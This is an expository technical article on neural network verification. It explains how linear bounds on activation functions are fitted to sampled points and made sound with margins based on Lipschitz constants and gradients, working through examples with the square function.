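# Making sampled linear bounds sound with Lipschitz margins in neural network verification

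## Linear bounds in neural network verification and what soundness requires

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs. In a standard case, an image classifier labels a picture correctly, and a verifier (the program that attempts the proof) tries to show that no small change to the pixels alters the label. An attack searches for a change that does alter the label, and finding one disproves the claim. However, a failed attack at some perturbation size does not guarantee that the model is safe at that size, as Tang (2022) points out in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*.

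A network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds constants, and passes each result through a nonlinear activation function, such as ReLU, which is max(0, x). In the formulation of Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, the inputs x range over a box, meaning that each coordinate has its own interval, and the property is a linear inequality aᵀy ≤ d on the output y. Verifying it then amounts to finding

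v* = max (aᵀy − d) over all x in the box,

and the property holds exactly when v* ≤ 0. For a classifier there is one such inequality per wrong label, requiring that label's score to stay below the right one's.

Verification would be trivial without activation functions, because the whole network would be one linear function, and a linear function over a box reaches its maximum at a corner given by the signs of its coefficients. But a ReLU has two linear pieces, so an exact analysis must work out which piece applies at each neuron, and the number of cases can double with every neuron. As Shmuel and Katz (2026) note in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, verification is NP-complete for networks with piecewise linear activation functions, so no known method handles every instance in time polynomial in the network's size.

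Verifiers that scale to larger networks give up exactness instead. They replace each activation function f with two linear functions, one below it and one above:

a₁x + b₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ a₂x + b₂ for all x in [l, u].

This pair is a linear relaxation of f. The pre-activation bounds l and u enclose the neuron's input for every network input under consideration. Several lines on each side would follow the function more closely, but the number of constraints would then grow exponentially from layer to layer, according to *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Verifiers therefore usually use one line per side.

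### Backsubstitution on a small network

Backsubstitution combines all these lines into a bound on the output. It starts from the expression at the output and replaces each neuron with one of its two lines, working backwards until only the network's inputs remain.

Take a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each in [0, 1], and one hidden layer of two neurons whose activation function is the square. (The square is an unusual activation function, but its bounds are easy to check by hand.)

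- Inputs to the neurons: z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/2
- Outputs of the neurons: h₁ = z₁² and h₂ = z₂²
- Output of the network: y = h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is y ≤ 0.8.

The pre-activation bounds come first. z₁ is just x₁, and z₂ is an average of two numbers in [0, 1], so both lie in [0, 1]. On that interval the square runs below the chord joining its endpoints and above its tangent at 1/2, which gives the relaxation

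z − 1/4 ≤ z² ≤ z.

Now the substitution. To bound y from above, the verifier looks at the sign in front of each neuron. h₁ enters with a plus, so y is largest when h₁ is largest, and the upper line applies: h₁ ≤ z₁. h₂ enters with a minus, so y is largest when h₂ is smallest, and here the lower line applies: h₂ ≥ z₂ − 1/4. Together,

y ≤ z₁ − z₂ + 1/4 = x₁ − (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/4 = x₁/2 − x₂/2 + 1/4.

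Only inputs are left. The last step, concretization, picks the worst corner of the box, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and returns y ≤ 0.75. That proves the property. The bound even happens to be exact, because the input (1, 0) really does produce 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. (Bounding y from below swaps the roles: the lower line for h₁, the upper line for h₂.)

Interval arithmetic, a cruder method, uses only the fact that h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1]. It gives y ≤ 1, which is too loose to prove the bound of 0.8. Backsubstitution gives a tighter bound because it tracks both neurons' dependence on x₁, so half of x₁ cancels. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) works through a ReLU network where the same effect lowers the upper bound on one neuron from 4 to 3, while the true maximum is 2. The paper also explains why it can help to substitute all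 the way back to the input, even though each substitution loosens the expression. The final expression is then evaluated over a more exact domain, which can more than outweigh the loosening.

In a deeper network, the pre-activation bounds are no longer obvious, so the verifier computes them by the same procedure, running it for every neuron in every earlier layer, once for the upper bound and once for the lower. Kern and colleagues give the resulting running time as quadratic in the number of layers. The intervals for one layer determine its relaxation, which affects the intervals of every later layer.

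### Soundness and incompleteness

Every inequality in the calculation above relied on the two lines lying on the correct side of the square throughout [0, 1]. A bound is sound if it holds at every point of the region. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, extend this definition to rules for bounding an operation. Such a rule is sound if, for any set of values that the incoming bounds allow, the outgoing bounds contain everything the operation can produce from that set. Developers have normally established this with pen-and-paper proofs. Checking individual points can refute a bound but cannot prove it sound, because the bound may still fail between them.

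Suppose the lower line for the square had come only from its values at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The best line that does not exceed those four values is z − 2/9 (derived in the next section). It touches the parabola at 1/3 and 2/3 and lies below it at 0 and 1, but it runs above the parabola between 1/3 and 2/3. At z = 1/2, the line equals 5/18, which is 1/36 more than the square's value of 1/4.

With this line in place of the tangent, backsubstitution on the same network gives

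y ≤ x₁/2 − x₂/2 + 2/9 ≤ 13/18 ≈ 0.722.

A verifier that used this bound would certify the property y ≤ 0.73, which is false because the input (1, 0) produces 0.75. The only error was in one line, which was wrong by 1/36 on the middle third of its interval. This error reached the output at full size because h₂ has weight −1 in the output. With a weight of −10, it would have been ten times as large. In a deeper network, a violated bound can also make the pre-activation bounds of a later neuron too narrow, so that a relaxation that is correct on the narrow interval fails to cover values that the neuron actually takes.

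The violated line gives the right answer for the original property, y ≤ 0.8. Unsoundness is hard to notice in such cases because a certificate based on a false bound looks the same as a valid one, and the property it certifies is often true.

A sound verifier can still be incomplete, meaning that it fails to prove some true properties. If we replace the lower line with the constant 0, which never exceeds z², backsubstitution gives y ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, and the verifier cannot prove y ≤ 0.8 even though it is true. When the computed bound on v* is positive, Kern and colleagues write, "no conclusions can be drawn"; in practice the tool reports "unknown". *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to split the input box, or the cases of an individual neuron, into parts and bound each part separately until every part has a proof or one of them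 yields a counterexample. Splitting takes more computing time, sometimes much more. If an unsound verifier issues a false certificate, the search ends without any further splitting.

### The gap

Sound lines differ in how tight they are. The usual measure of tightness is the gap, the area between a bound and the function. For an upper bound h on a function σ over [l, u], *DualApp* (2022) defines the gap as the integral of h(x) − σ(x) from l to u. With several variables, the gap is a volume. The table below lists three sound lower lines for the square on [0, 1] and the bounds on y that each gives in the small network, always with the chord as the upper line. The true range of y is from −1/3 to 0.75.

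| Lower line for z² | Gap | Upper bound on y | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 1 | −1 |
| z/2 − 1/16 (tangent at 1/4) | 0.146 | 0.8125 | −0.5625 |
| z − 1/4 (tangent at 1/2) | 0.083 | 0.75 | −0.75 |

A smaller gap always means a stronger result in the third column, but not in the last. To prove the true bound y ≥ −0.6, a verifier needs the tangent at 1/4, although its gap is nearly twice that of the tangent at 1/2. This is because a lower line of slope 1/2 for h₁ contributes x₁/2, which the upper line for h₂ cancels exactly, so the worst case no longer depends on x₁.

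Minimising the gap between a linear bound and the function is a sensible guess made one neuron at a time, without considering the rest of the network. A line that is closer to the function than another at every point of the interval cannot do worse within a layer, and *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) proves that bounds that are tightest in this sense stay tightest through one layer. Most competing lines cross, though, and then the area between line and function measures only average closeness over the interval, whereas the certificate depends on the inputs where the worst case occurs.

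Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal in a network with two hidden neurons that use the sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The goal was to prove that an output stays above 0. Minimal-area lines, 0.055 apart, gave a computed range of [−0.079, 6.073], so the proof failed. The tangents at the two ends of the interval are about 0.34 apart, but they gave a narrower range of [0.177, 5.817], and the proof succeeded.

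In their comparison of three existing tools on 20 networks, RobustVerifier, whose lines are generally looser, certified the smallest perturbation radius on every network. Of the two tighter tools, VeriNet certified the larger radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on 7, and their radii never differed by more than 0.0004. This suggests that tightness reliably predicts which tool certifies a larger radius only when the difference in tightness is large. Some verifiers go further and adjust the slopes to suit the network as a whole.

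The gap is a valid way to rank lines only if they are already sound. For the violated line z − 2/9, the same integral is 0.056, less than for any line in the table, because the integrand is negative where the line is on the wrong side.

### Functions without a ready formula

Once the slope m of an upper line is fixed, the lowest sound offset is the maximum of f(x) − mx over [l, u]. For a lower line, the highest sound offset is the minimum of the same expression. Whether a function has a convenient formula for these offsets depends largely on whether someone can solve this optimization problem by hand.

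For ReLU it is easy. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the function is linear on the whole interval and both lines coincide with it. Otherwise

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the chord between the endpoints, which cannot fall below ReLU because ReLU is convex (it only bends upwards). The square is also convex, which is why a chord and a tangent sufficed above. It needs no sampling, and it makes a good test case for methods that do sample, since the right answer is known. The sigmoid takes more work, but the extreme points of f(x) − mx satisfy the quadratic equation s − s² = m, where s is the sigmoid's value.

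GELU, the activation function used in GPT and BERT, is x·Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The corresponding equation for GELU is Φ(x) + xΦ′(x) = m, and no simple formula solves it for x. Mish, which is x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), has the same problem. Both functions bend upwards in some places and downwards in others, so neither a chord nor a tangent is safe without a check. Hand-made relaxations are still possible, and α-CROWN, the method behind the tool that won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2025, has one for GELU. But deriving them is slow, and Biktairov and Deshmukh observe in *SOL* that "human ingenuity" had supplied bounds for only a handful of the most popular functions. Paulsen and Wang (2022) add in *LinSyn* that handcrafted bounds can also be suboptimal. A verifier can also break a function into simpler operations with known bounds, as α-CROWN does with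 Mish, though Kern and colleagues warn that this can loosen the result and require more computation.

Deriving linear bounds by hand is impractical for image rotation, even for a patient expert. When an image is rotated by an angle θ, each pixel of the new image is a weighted average of the original pixels around the point it came from. As θ grows, that point moves along an arc and passes from one group of original pixels to the next. The pixel's brightness is therefore a piecewise trigonometric function of θ. This function differs for every pixel of every image, so each derivation would cover only one pixel of one image.

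A computer can evaluate all these functions at any chosen point, so researchers fit a line to sampled values and then restore soundness. Kern and colleagues find this approach in earlier work on geometric transformations and on recurrent networks.

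## Fitting a linear bound to sampled points

The usual way to make the fit comes from the work on rotated images. In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, computed a pixel's brightness at a number of sampled angles and left the choice of line to a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear in the unknowns. For a function f on [l, u] with sampled points x₁, …, x_N, the program for a lower line ax + b is

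minimise (1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ) − (axᵢ + b)]

subject to axᵢ + b ≤ f(xᵢ) for i = 1, …, N.

The program minimizes the mean distance from the line up to the sampled values, and its constraints keep the line from exceeding any of them. It is linear in the unknowns a and b however complicated f is, because f enters only through the sampled values f(xᵢ). An upper line needs the same program with the signs reversed. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen et al., 2020) uses this method for functions of two variables, such as σ(x)·tanh(y), where σ is the sigmoid. The bound is then a plane with three unknowns.

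For f(x) = x² with samples at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the constraints are

- b ≤ 0
- a/3 + b ≤ 1/9
- 2a/3 + b ≤ 4/9
- a + b ≤ 1

The sampled points average 1/2 and their values average 7/18, so the mean distance is 7/18 − (a/2 + b), which shrinks as the line's height at 1/2 rises. Adding the two middle constraints and halving the result gives a/2 + b ≤ 5/18. The height reaches 5/18 only if both middle constraints hold with equality, which forces a = 1 and b = −2/9. This line also satisfies the other two constraints, so the sampled fit is x − 2/9.

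To find out how far such a line is from being sound, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, define a violation function, which for a lower bound is the bound minus the function. (They apply it to bounds with several pieces, but a single line works the same way.) Here it is

v(x) = x − 2/9 − x² = 1/36 − (x − 1/2)².

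The maximum violation is the largest value of this function, which in the previous section's example is 1/36, at x = 1/2. Lowering the line by 1/36 gives the tangent x − 1/4, and any smaller shift would leave the line too high at x = 1/2. Paulsen and Wang use the opposite sign, so a negative value in their paper means the bound is unsound.

The maximum violation is easy to find for a parabola, but the violation function for a pixel under rotation is neither convex nor smooth, and Batten and colleagues describe computing its exact maximum as hard. A verifier therefore shifts the line by a margin that it can compute and that is at least as large as the maximum violation.

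### The gap depends on the height at one point

In the example, the mean distance depended only on the line's height at 1/2. Biktairov and Deshmukh prove that the gap itself has this property for any function and any bounded convex region. They work with upper bounds; the version for lower bounds is as follows.

Let g(x) = a·x + b be a sound lower bound for f over a region R of volume V (the length, if R is an interval). Since g never exceeds f, the gap is the integral of f minus the integral of g. The second integral is

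∫ (a·x + b) dx = a·∫ x dx + bV = V(a·x_c + b) = V·g(x_c),

where x_c = (1/V)∫ x dx is the region's centre of mass. For an interval or a box, that is the midpoint. Hence

gap = ∫ f(x) dx − V·g(x_c).

The integral of f is the same for every candidate, so the tightest sound line is the one highest at the centre. For f(x) = x² on [0, 1], the gap is 1/3 − g(1/2). The three sound lines in the earlier table have heights 0, 3/16 and 1/4 at the centre, which gives the gaps listed there.

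The formula also shows that a line's slope affects the gap only through the line's height at the centre of the interval. All the lower lines αx for ReLU on [−1, 1] pass through the origin, so they all have the same gap, 1/2. If the interval extends further to the right of zero than to the left, its centre is positive and α = 1 is best, while α = 0 is best if it extends further to the left. Hand-designed relaxations of ReLU already used this rule.

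The sampled program therefore does not need to estimate the integral. Balunović and colleagues treat the mean distance over random points as a Monte Carlo estimate of it. Biktairov and Deshmukh instead optimise the line's value at the exact centre, subject to the same constraints. Paulsen and Wang minimise the volume under an upper bound, and report that minimising the volume between the bound and the function gave "almost identical results". The results are so close because the two volumes differ by a constant, as the formula shows.

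The mean-distance program maximises the line's height at the average of the sampled points. This average is the centre when the samples are evenly spaced, but usually not when they are random. Suppose the samples for the square are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, which average 0.34. The mean-distance program returns 0.6x − 0.08, while the program that uses the centre returns 1.4x − 0.4.

### The best sound line

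A sound lower line cannot exceed f(x_c) at the centre x_c. For the square, f(x_c) is 1/4, and the line x − 1/4 reaches this value there. So no sound line has a gap smaller than 1/12, and the corrected fit is optimal.

For some functions, even the best linear lower bound leaves a large gap. The curve (x² − 1)² on [−2, 2] is shaped like a W, with minima of 0 at x = −1 and x = 1. A line that is at or below 0 at both minima is also at or below 0 halfway between them, at x = 0. The best lower line is therefore the constant 0, which is 1 below the curve at x = 0.

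The convex hull of the graph gives the limit in general. The hull is the smallest convex set that contains the graph, and its lower edge follows f in some places and spans the dents with straight segments in others. A line is a sound lower bound for f exactly when it is a lower bound for this edge:

- If the line stays below the edge, it stays below f, because the edge is never above f.
- If the line stays below f, the whole graph lies in the set of points on or above the line. That set is convex, so it contains the hull too.

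The hull's lower edge is a convex function, so some line touches it at the centre x_c and never rises above it. This gives Biktairov and Deshmukh's optimality criterion, restated here for lower bounds: a sound line is optimal if and only if it meets the hull's lower edge at x_c.

For a convex function on an interval, the best lower line is the tangent at the midpoint. For a concave function, it is the chord between the endpoints. For a concave function of d variables on a box, a linear program over the function's values at the 2ᵈ corners gives a sound and exactly optimal lower bound. Sampling is therefore worthwhile only for functions that are neither convex nor concave, such as GELU or the brightness of a rotated pixel.

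The same criterion applies to the sampled fit, with the sampled points replacing the graph. In the example, the lower edge of the samples' hull is made of line segments, and the one over the centre runs from (1/3, 1/9) to (2/3, 4/9). Extending it gives the line x − 2/9.

For functions of one variable, Biktairov and Deshmukh use this to avoid a general-purpose solver. They guess the line's height at the centre and check whether any slope works with it. For a lower line, each sample to the right of the centre gives an upper limit on the slope, and each sample to the left gives a lower limit. In the example, a height of 1/4 allows slopes from 5/6 to 7/6, a height of 5/18 allows only slope 1, and anything higher allows none. They find the optimal height by repeatedly halving the range of possible heights. They tested this method on 2,000 random problems for each of three activation functions,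 with 500 points per problem, and it was faster than the optimization packages Gurobi and SciPy at every accuracy they tried.

Image transformations need a separate fit for every pixel. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replace the solver with a formula that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once. An optimal line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise raising it slightly would reduce the mean distance. They therefore try each sample as the touching point and choose only the slope. The admissible slopes form an interval, and the mean distance changes linearly with the slope, so the best slope is at one end of the interval. The best of these candidate lines is an exact optimum of the original program.

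### Why the fit usually crosses the function

A sound bound must satisfy one constraint for each point in the region, but the sampled program keeps only N of these constraints. Biktairov and Deshmukh note that dropping constraints generally produces a solution that violates the original ones.

The violation function is zero at any sample the line touches. If such a sample lies inside the interval and f is smooth there, the violation function has slope a − f′(xᵢ) at that sample. If this slope is nonzero, the violation function is positive immediately to one side of the sample. The fit can therefore be sound only if the line is tangent to f at every such sample. The program contains no derivatives, so it would produce a tangent line only by coincidence. In the example, the line has slope 1, but the parabola has slopes 2/3 and 4/3 at the two points where they touch.

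Some fitted lines are already sound. The upper fit for the square is one, because it touches the samples at 0 and 1, the ends of the interval, and is therefore the chord. A line can also touch a function at a kink without crossing it, as αx does with ReLU at zero.

Violations can also occur beyond the outermost samples. Balunović and colleagues consider the brightness of one pixel as they rotate a handwritten digit by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 (about 0.785). At the random angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the brightness is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The program returns the lower line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which passes through the first and last of these points. At φ = 0 the line is at 1.07, above the maximum possible brightness of 1. They search for the maximum violation, find that it is between 0.08 and 0.10, and lower the line to 0.97 − 0.90φ. A sample at φ = 0 would have ruled out the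 original line, but random sampling almost never picks an endpoint.

### A floor under the gap

An unsound fit can still show how good the best sound bound could be. The line x − 2/9 has a signed gap of 1/3 − 5/18 = 1/18, where the stretch in which the line is too high counts as negative. This is smaller than the best sound line's gap of 1/12.

It could not have been larger. Every sound line satisfies the constraints at the samples, so the best sound line is one of the candidates in the sampled program. If the program maximises the height at the exact centre, the fit is at least as high there as the best sound line, and its signed gap is at most the best sound gap. Lowering the fit by the maximum violation makes it sound and adds V times that amount to the gap. Therefore

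signed gap of the fit ≤ best sound gap ≤ signed gap of the fit + V × maximum violation.

In the example, the right-hand side is 1/18 + 1/36 = 1/12, so the corrected line reaches the optimum exactly.

The left-hand inequality is useful when the optimum is unknown. For example, the tangent to the square at 1/4 has a gap of 0.146. Subtracting 1/18 from this shows that no other sound line could reduce the gap by more than 0.090, and the largest possible reduction is in fact 0.0625. Biktairov and Deshmukh use the same reasoning in their stopping rule. Once the shift times the volume is below the tolerance, the shifted bound's gap is within the tolerance of the best possible gap.

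The floor depends on using the true centre, so a fit that minimises the mean distance to random samples gives only an approximate floor. With the uneven samples above, the mean-distance program returned 0.6x − 0.08. This line is unsound, yet its signed gap is 0.113, which is more than 1/12.

### The number and placement of samples

For the square, a fit that touches two neighbouring samples p and q is the line (p + q)x − pq. Its maximum violation is (q − p)²/4, at the midpoint m = (p + q)/2. Lowering the line by that amount gives the tangent at m, whose gap is 1/12 + (m − 1/2)².

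The violation thus depends on the spacing of the two samples around the centre, and the final gap depends on how far their midpoint is from the centre. With ten evenly spaced samples, the maximum violation falls from 1/36 to 1/324. But a thousand extra samples between 0 and 1/4 would change nothing if the program uses the true centre. This is a reason to add samples near the touching points, as adaptive sampling does.

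An extra sample can make the final bound worse. Suppose we add a fifth sample at 1/2. Every line through (1/2, 1/4) with a slope between 5/6 and 7/6 is now optimal for the program. One of them is the tangent x − 1/4, but many solvers return a line with an extreme slope, such as 5x/6 − 1/6. The maximum violation of that line is 1/144, a quarter of what it was with four samples, but its gap after the correction is 0.090, compared with 0.083 for the four-sample fit.

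Ryou and colleagues also find that the result is sensitive to the choice of samples. They take advantage of this by computing several corrected bounds for the same function and combining them in the way that best helps prove the property being verified.

In practice, a few samples are often enough. Cohen and colleagues certified handwritten-digit images against rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, splitting the range into 6-degree intervals. They saw no major improvement beyond 10 samples per interval. Going from 1,000 samples to 10 left the certified share at 86% and cut the time per image from 1.14 to 0.13 seconds. With half-degree intervals, the number of samples made no difference, probably because a pixel's brightness changes almost linearly over so small a rotation. A correction can make any line sound, but they report that starting from a fitted one significantly improves precision.

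Balunović and colleagues tested different sample counts and correction tolerances on small rotations combined with scaling. With 100 samples, tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the certified share from 54.8% to 96.5%. Using 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001 added only 1.7 percentage points and increased the time to compute the bounds from 1.2 to 46.1 seconds. They also prove that, with enough samples, the gap of the corrected bound exceeds the optimum by at most the tolerance plus an arbitrarily small amount, with high probability. The theorem does not specify how many samples a particular function needs.

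No number of samples makes the uncorrected fit safe. For any c > 0, the function x² − c·sin²(3πx) equals x² at the four sample points 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the sine term vanishes there. The fit is therefore still x − 2/9. At x = 1/2, however, the function equals 1/4 − c, and the fit exceeds it by 1/36 + c, which is the maximum violation. Since c can be any positive number, the violation can be arbitrarily large without changing the samples. For N evenly spaced samples, replacing 3π with (N − 1)π gives the same result.

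Random samples can support a weaker, statistical claim. Scenario optimization solves an optimization problem on random samples and guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the solution satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − Δ. *SAVER* (2024) applies this method to the verification of whole networks. For a linear bound, the guarantee would limit how much of the region violates the bound, but not the size of the violation there. In the construction above, a very large c makes the function oscillate steeply between the samples. A verifier can exclude such functions only if it has a limit on how fast f can change.

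## How a Lipschitz constant turns the fit into a guaranteed bound

A function v is Lipschitz continuous on a region if there is a number L such that

|v(x) − v(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all x and y in the region.

Kern and colleagues state this definition for functions on an interval. Any L that satisfies the inequality is a Lipschitz constant of v, and so is every larger number. For a differentiable function on an interval, the smallest Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of the slope. The function x² has slopes from 0 to 2 on [0, 1], so its smallest Lipschitz constant there is 2.

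Such a constant rules out the functions that ended the previous section. The violation of x² − c·sin²(3πx) is 0 at x = 1/3 and 1/36 + c at x = 1/2. If L is a Lipschitz constant of the violation function, the violation rises by at most L/6 between these points, so c is at most L/6 − 1/36.

### From the samples to the whole region

Let v be the violation function of a fitted lower bound. The argument has three premises:

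1. The verifier has the value of v at every sample.
2. Every point of the region lies within a distance δ of some sample.
3. L is a Lipschitz constant of v on the region.

Take any point x and let xᵢ be the sample nearest to it. By the third premise, v(x) exceeds v(xᵢ) by at most L·|x − xᵢ|, and by the second, that distance is at most δ. Hence

v(x) ≤ v(xᵢ) + Lδ ≤ (largest sampled violation) + Lδ.

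The right-hand side does not depend on x, so it is at least as large as the maximum violation. Lowering the bound by this amount makes it sound everywhere. A fitted line touches at least one sample and exceeds none, so its largest sampled violation is 0 and the margin is Lδ.

No smaller margin would be safe given only the samples and the Lipschitz constant. In the running example, no point is more than δ = 1/6 from a sample. With L = 1, the violation could rise from 0 at x = 1/3 to 1/6 at x = 1/2 and fall back to 0 at x = 2/3. The true violation for the square reaches only 1/36, but the four samples and the constant do not rule out a violation of 1/6.

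Dobrovoczki and Kis (2025) use the same argument outside neural network verification. In *Optimization techniques for modeling with piecewise-linear functions*, they approximate nonlinear functions by piecewise linear ones, for example to schedule a hydropower plant. On each piece, the true error is at most the largest sampled error plus (L + L̂)r, where L is the function's Lipschitz constant, L̂ is the steepness of the approximation, and r is the distance within which every point has a sample. To guarantee accuracy ε, they choose r so that the second term is ε/2, and accept the approximation once the largest sampled error is also at most ε/2. Denser samples would leave more of ε for the sampled error, but each check would require more function values.

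### What happens when a premise fails

The first premise is the easiest to satisfy, but a verifier can still violate it by assuming that the solution meets the linear program's constraints exactly. A numerical solver may return a line that is slightly above one of the samples. The bound is still sound if the verifier recomputes the violations and includes the largest one in the margin. Otherwise, the margin may be too small by the size of that violation. The check can use different samples from the fit, so a verifier can fit a line to a few points and check it on many.

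The second premise concerns the largest hole between samples, and the number of samples is a poor measure of it. Without the sample at 1/3, the point x = 1/3 would be 1/3 away from both of its neighbours, and the margin would have to double from L/6 to L/3. Random sampling does not fix δ in advance, so the verifier must measure the holes or fill them. Dobrovoczki and Kis fill them with a procedure that places points at random, finds the grid cells that the points do not yet fully cover, and keeps subdividing and sampling those cells until the points cover everything.

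If L is too small, the margin may be too small, and the samples alone can't be used to detect the error. In the example, the violations at the four samples are −2/9, 0, 0 and −2/9. Estimating the steepness on the middle third from the two samples at its ends gives 0, which would leave the line where it is, 1/36 too high at x = 1/2. A valid constant has to be derived from the function's formula, as the next section explains.

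Some functions have no Lipschitz constant. The slope of √x grows without limit as x approaches 0, so no L works on [0, 1]. This function occurs in one of the benchmarks in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025), which approximates physical systems with neural networks and proves bounds on the error. A function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant either. On a region where either problem occurs, the verifier needs a different kind of correction.

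### Two valid constants for the same line

In the running example, the violation function x − 2/9 − x² has slope 1 − 2x, which runs from 1 to −1 on [0, 1], so its smallest Lipschitz constant is L = 1. The margin is then 1/6, and the corrected line is x − 7/18. Its gap is 1/18 + 1/6 = 2/9, compared with 1/12 for the best sound line.

Often a verifier has a Lipschitz constant for f but not for the violation function. It can still get a valid one by adding the steepness of the line:

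|v(x) − v(y)| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| + |a|·|x − y| ≤ (L_f + |a|)·|x − y|.

For the square, this gives L = 2 + 1 = 3. The margin becomes 1/2, and the corrected line x − 13/18 has a gap of 5/9. The constant bound x² ≥ 0 has a smaller gap, 1/3, and needs no samples or linear program.

The sum is so pessimistic because it covers the case where the line rises while the function falls. Here both rise, so most of their change cancels in the difference.

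Even when the fit is good, a valid margin can make the resulting bound too loose to be useful. In the small network from the first section, the output is y = h₁ − h₂ and the property to prove is y ≤ 0.8. With a margin of 1/6, backsubstitution gives y ≤ 0.889, so the proof fails, although the exact correction gave y ≤ 0.75. With a margin of 1/2, it gives y ≤ 1.222, which is worse than the bound of 1 from interval arithmetic.

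More samples would help in both cases, since δ shrinks when they are closer together. Twelve evenly spaced samples are enough to prove y ≤ 0.8 with L = 1, and thirty-two are enough with L = 3. Either number takes little computation for a function of one variable. With d variables, however, dividing δ by three takes about 3ᵈ times as many samples, so the extra computation needed for a loose constant grows quickly with d.

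### Several variables

With several variables, one constant for all directions can be wasteful. Batten and colleagues instead use a separate constant Lₘ for each coordinate m of the transformation, such as the rotation angle or the scaling factor. Moving from one point to another then changes the violation by at most the sum of Lₘ times the movement in each coordinate. From the violation at a single point κ₀ of a box with side lengths hₘ, they get limits on both sides:

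v(κ₀) ≤ maximum violation ≤ v(κ₀) + Σ Lₘhₘ.

The upper limit uses the full side lengths because κ₀ may lie anywhere in the box, even in a corner. If κ₀ is the centre, half of each length is enough. For the square function, the violation at the centre of [0, 1] is 1/36 and L = 1, so the maximum violation is between 1/36 and 1/36 + 1/2. The maximum is in fact 1/36, but one value is not enough to prove this.

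Suppose the violation can change by 1 per unit of the first parameter but by only 0.01 per unit of the second, and the box measures 0.1 by 1. The sum is then 1 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.11. A single constant for straight-line distance would have to be at least 1 to cover the first parameter. Multiplied by the box's diagonal, it would give a margin of just over 1, about nine times the sum.

L must also be valid for the distance used in the second premise. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ has Lipschitz constant √2 for straight-line distance. Increasing both coordinates by 1 moves the input a straight-line distance of √2 and increases the function by 2, which is the most this constant allows. If distance is instead the largest change in any coordinate, the input moves a distance of only 1, and a constant of √2 would allow an increase of only about 1.41. The correct constant for this distance is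 2.

### Margins from the gradient

SOL, the method of Biktairov and Deshmukh, divides the region into cells with a sample xᵢ at the centre of each. For every cell it computes a threshold Δᵢ. If the line clears the function by at least Δᵢ at the sample, it is sound throughout the cell. Where the clearance is smaller, the line must move by the difference, so the shift for the whole region is

η = max over i of (Δᵢ − clearance at xᵢ).

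Biktairov and Deshmukh derive two thresholds, which are the same for upper and lower bounds.

The first uses only a Lipschitz constant L₁ of f. Between the sample and any other point of the cell, at most δ away, the line can move by |a|δ and the function by L₁δ, so a clearance of (|a| + L₁)δ is enough. They then replace the slope by a limit that does not depend on the fit, |a| ≤ G·L₁, which gives

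Δ = (1 + G)L₁δ.

The factor G depends on the shape of the region and the positions of the samples. For functions of one variable, G is 1, because the fit is never steeper than the steepest chord between two samples, and no chord of f is steeper than L₁. In the example, with L₁ = 2 and δ = 1/6, the threshold is 2 · 2 · 1/6 = 2/3. This is larger than the margin of 1/2 calculated earlier because it allows for a fit with slope 2, while the actual fit has slope 1. But the threshold can be computed before the fit, so a verifier can use it to decide how many samples to take.

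With more variables, G can exceed 1. A plane through three samples can be much steeper than the function if the samples lie almost on a line, because a small difference in height across the narrow direction tilts the whole plane. Dobrovoczki and Kis prove that, in the related case of a plane through the function's values at a triangle's corners, the steepness is at most L/sin α, where α is the triangle's smallest angle. This limit is about 2.9L for an angle of 20 degrees. They therefore redraw triangles that are too thin.

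The second threshold also uses the gradient, which is the slope in the case of one variable. Let L₂ be a Lipschitz constant of the gradient, so that the slope of f changes by at most L₂ per unit of distance. Near a sample, f then stays close to its tangent there:

|f(x) − f(xᵢ) − f′(xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)| ≤ ½L₂|x − xᵢ|².

The fitted line and the tangent at xᵢ are both straight, so the distance between them changes at the constant rate |a − f′(xᵢ)|. Adding the two effects gives a threshold of

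|a − f′(xᵢ)|δ + ½L₂δ².

SOL uses the smaller of the two thresholds. For x², L₂ = 2. At the sample x = 1/3, where the line touches the parabola, the line has slope 1 and the parabola has slope 2/3, so the threshold is (1/3)(1/6) + 1/36 = 1/12. The threshold is the same at x = 2/3. At 0 and 1, the threshold is 7/36 but the clearance is 8/36, so no shift is needed there, and η = 1/12.

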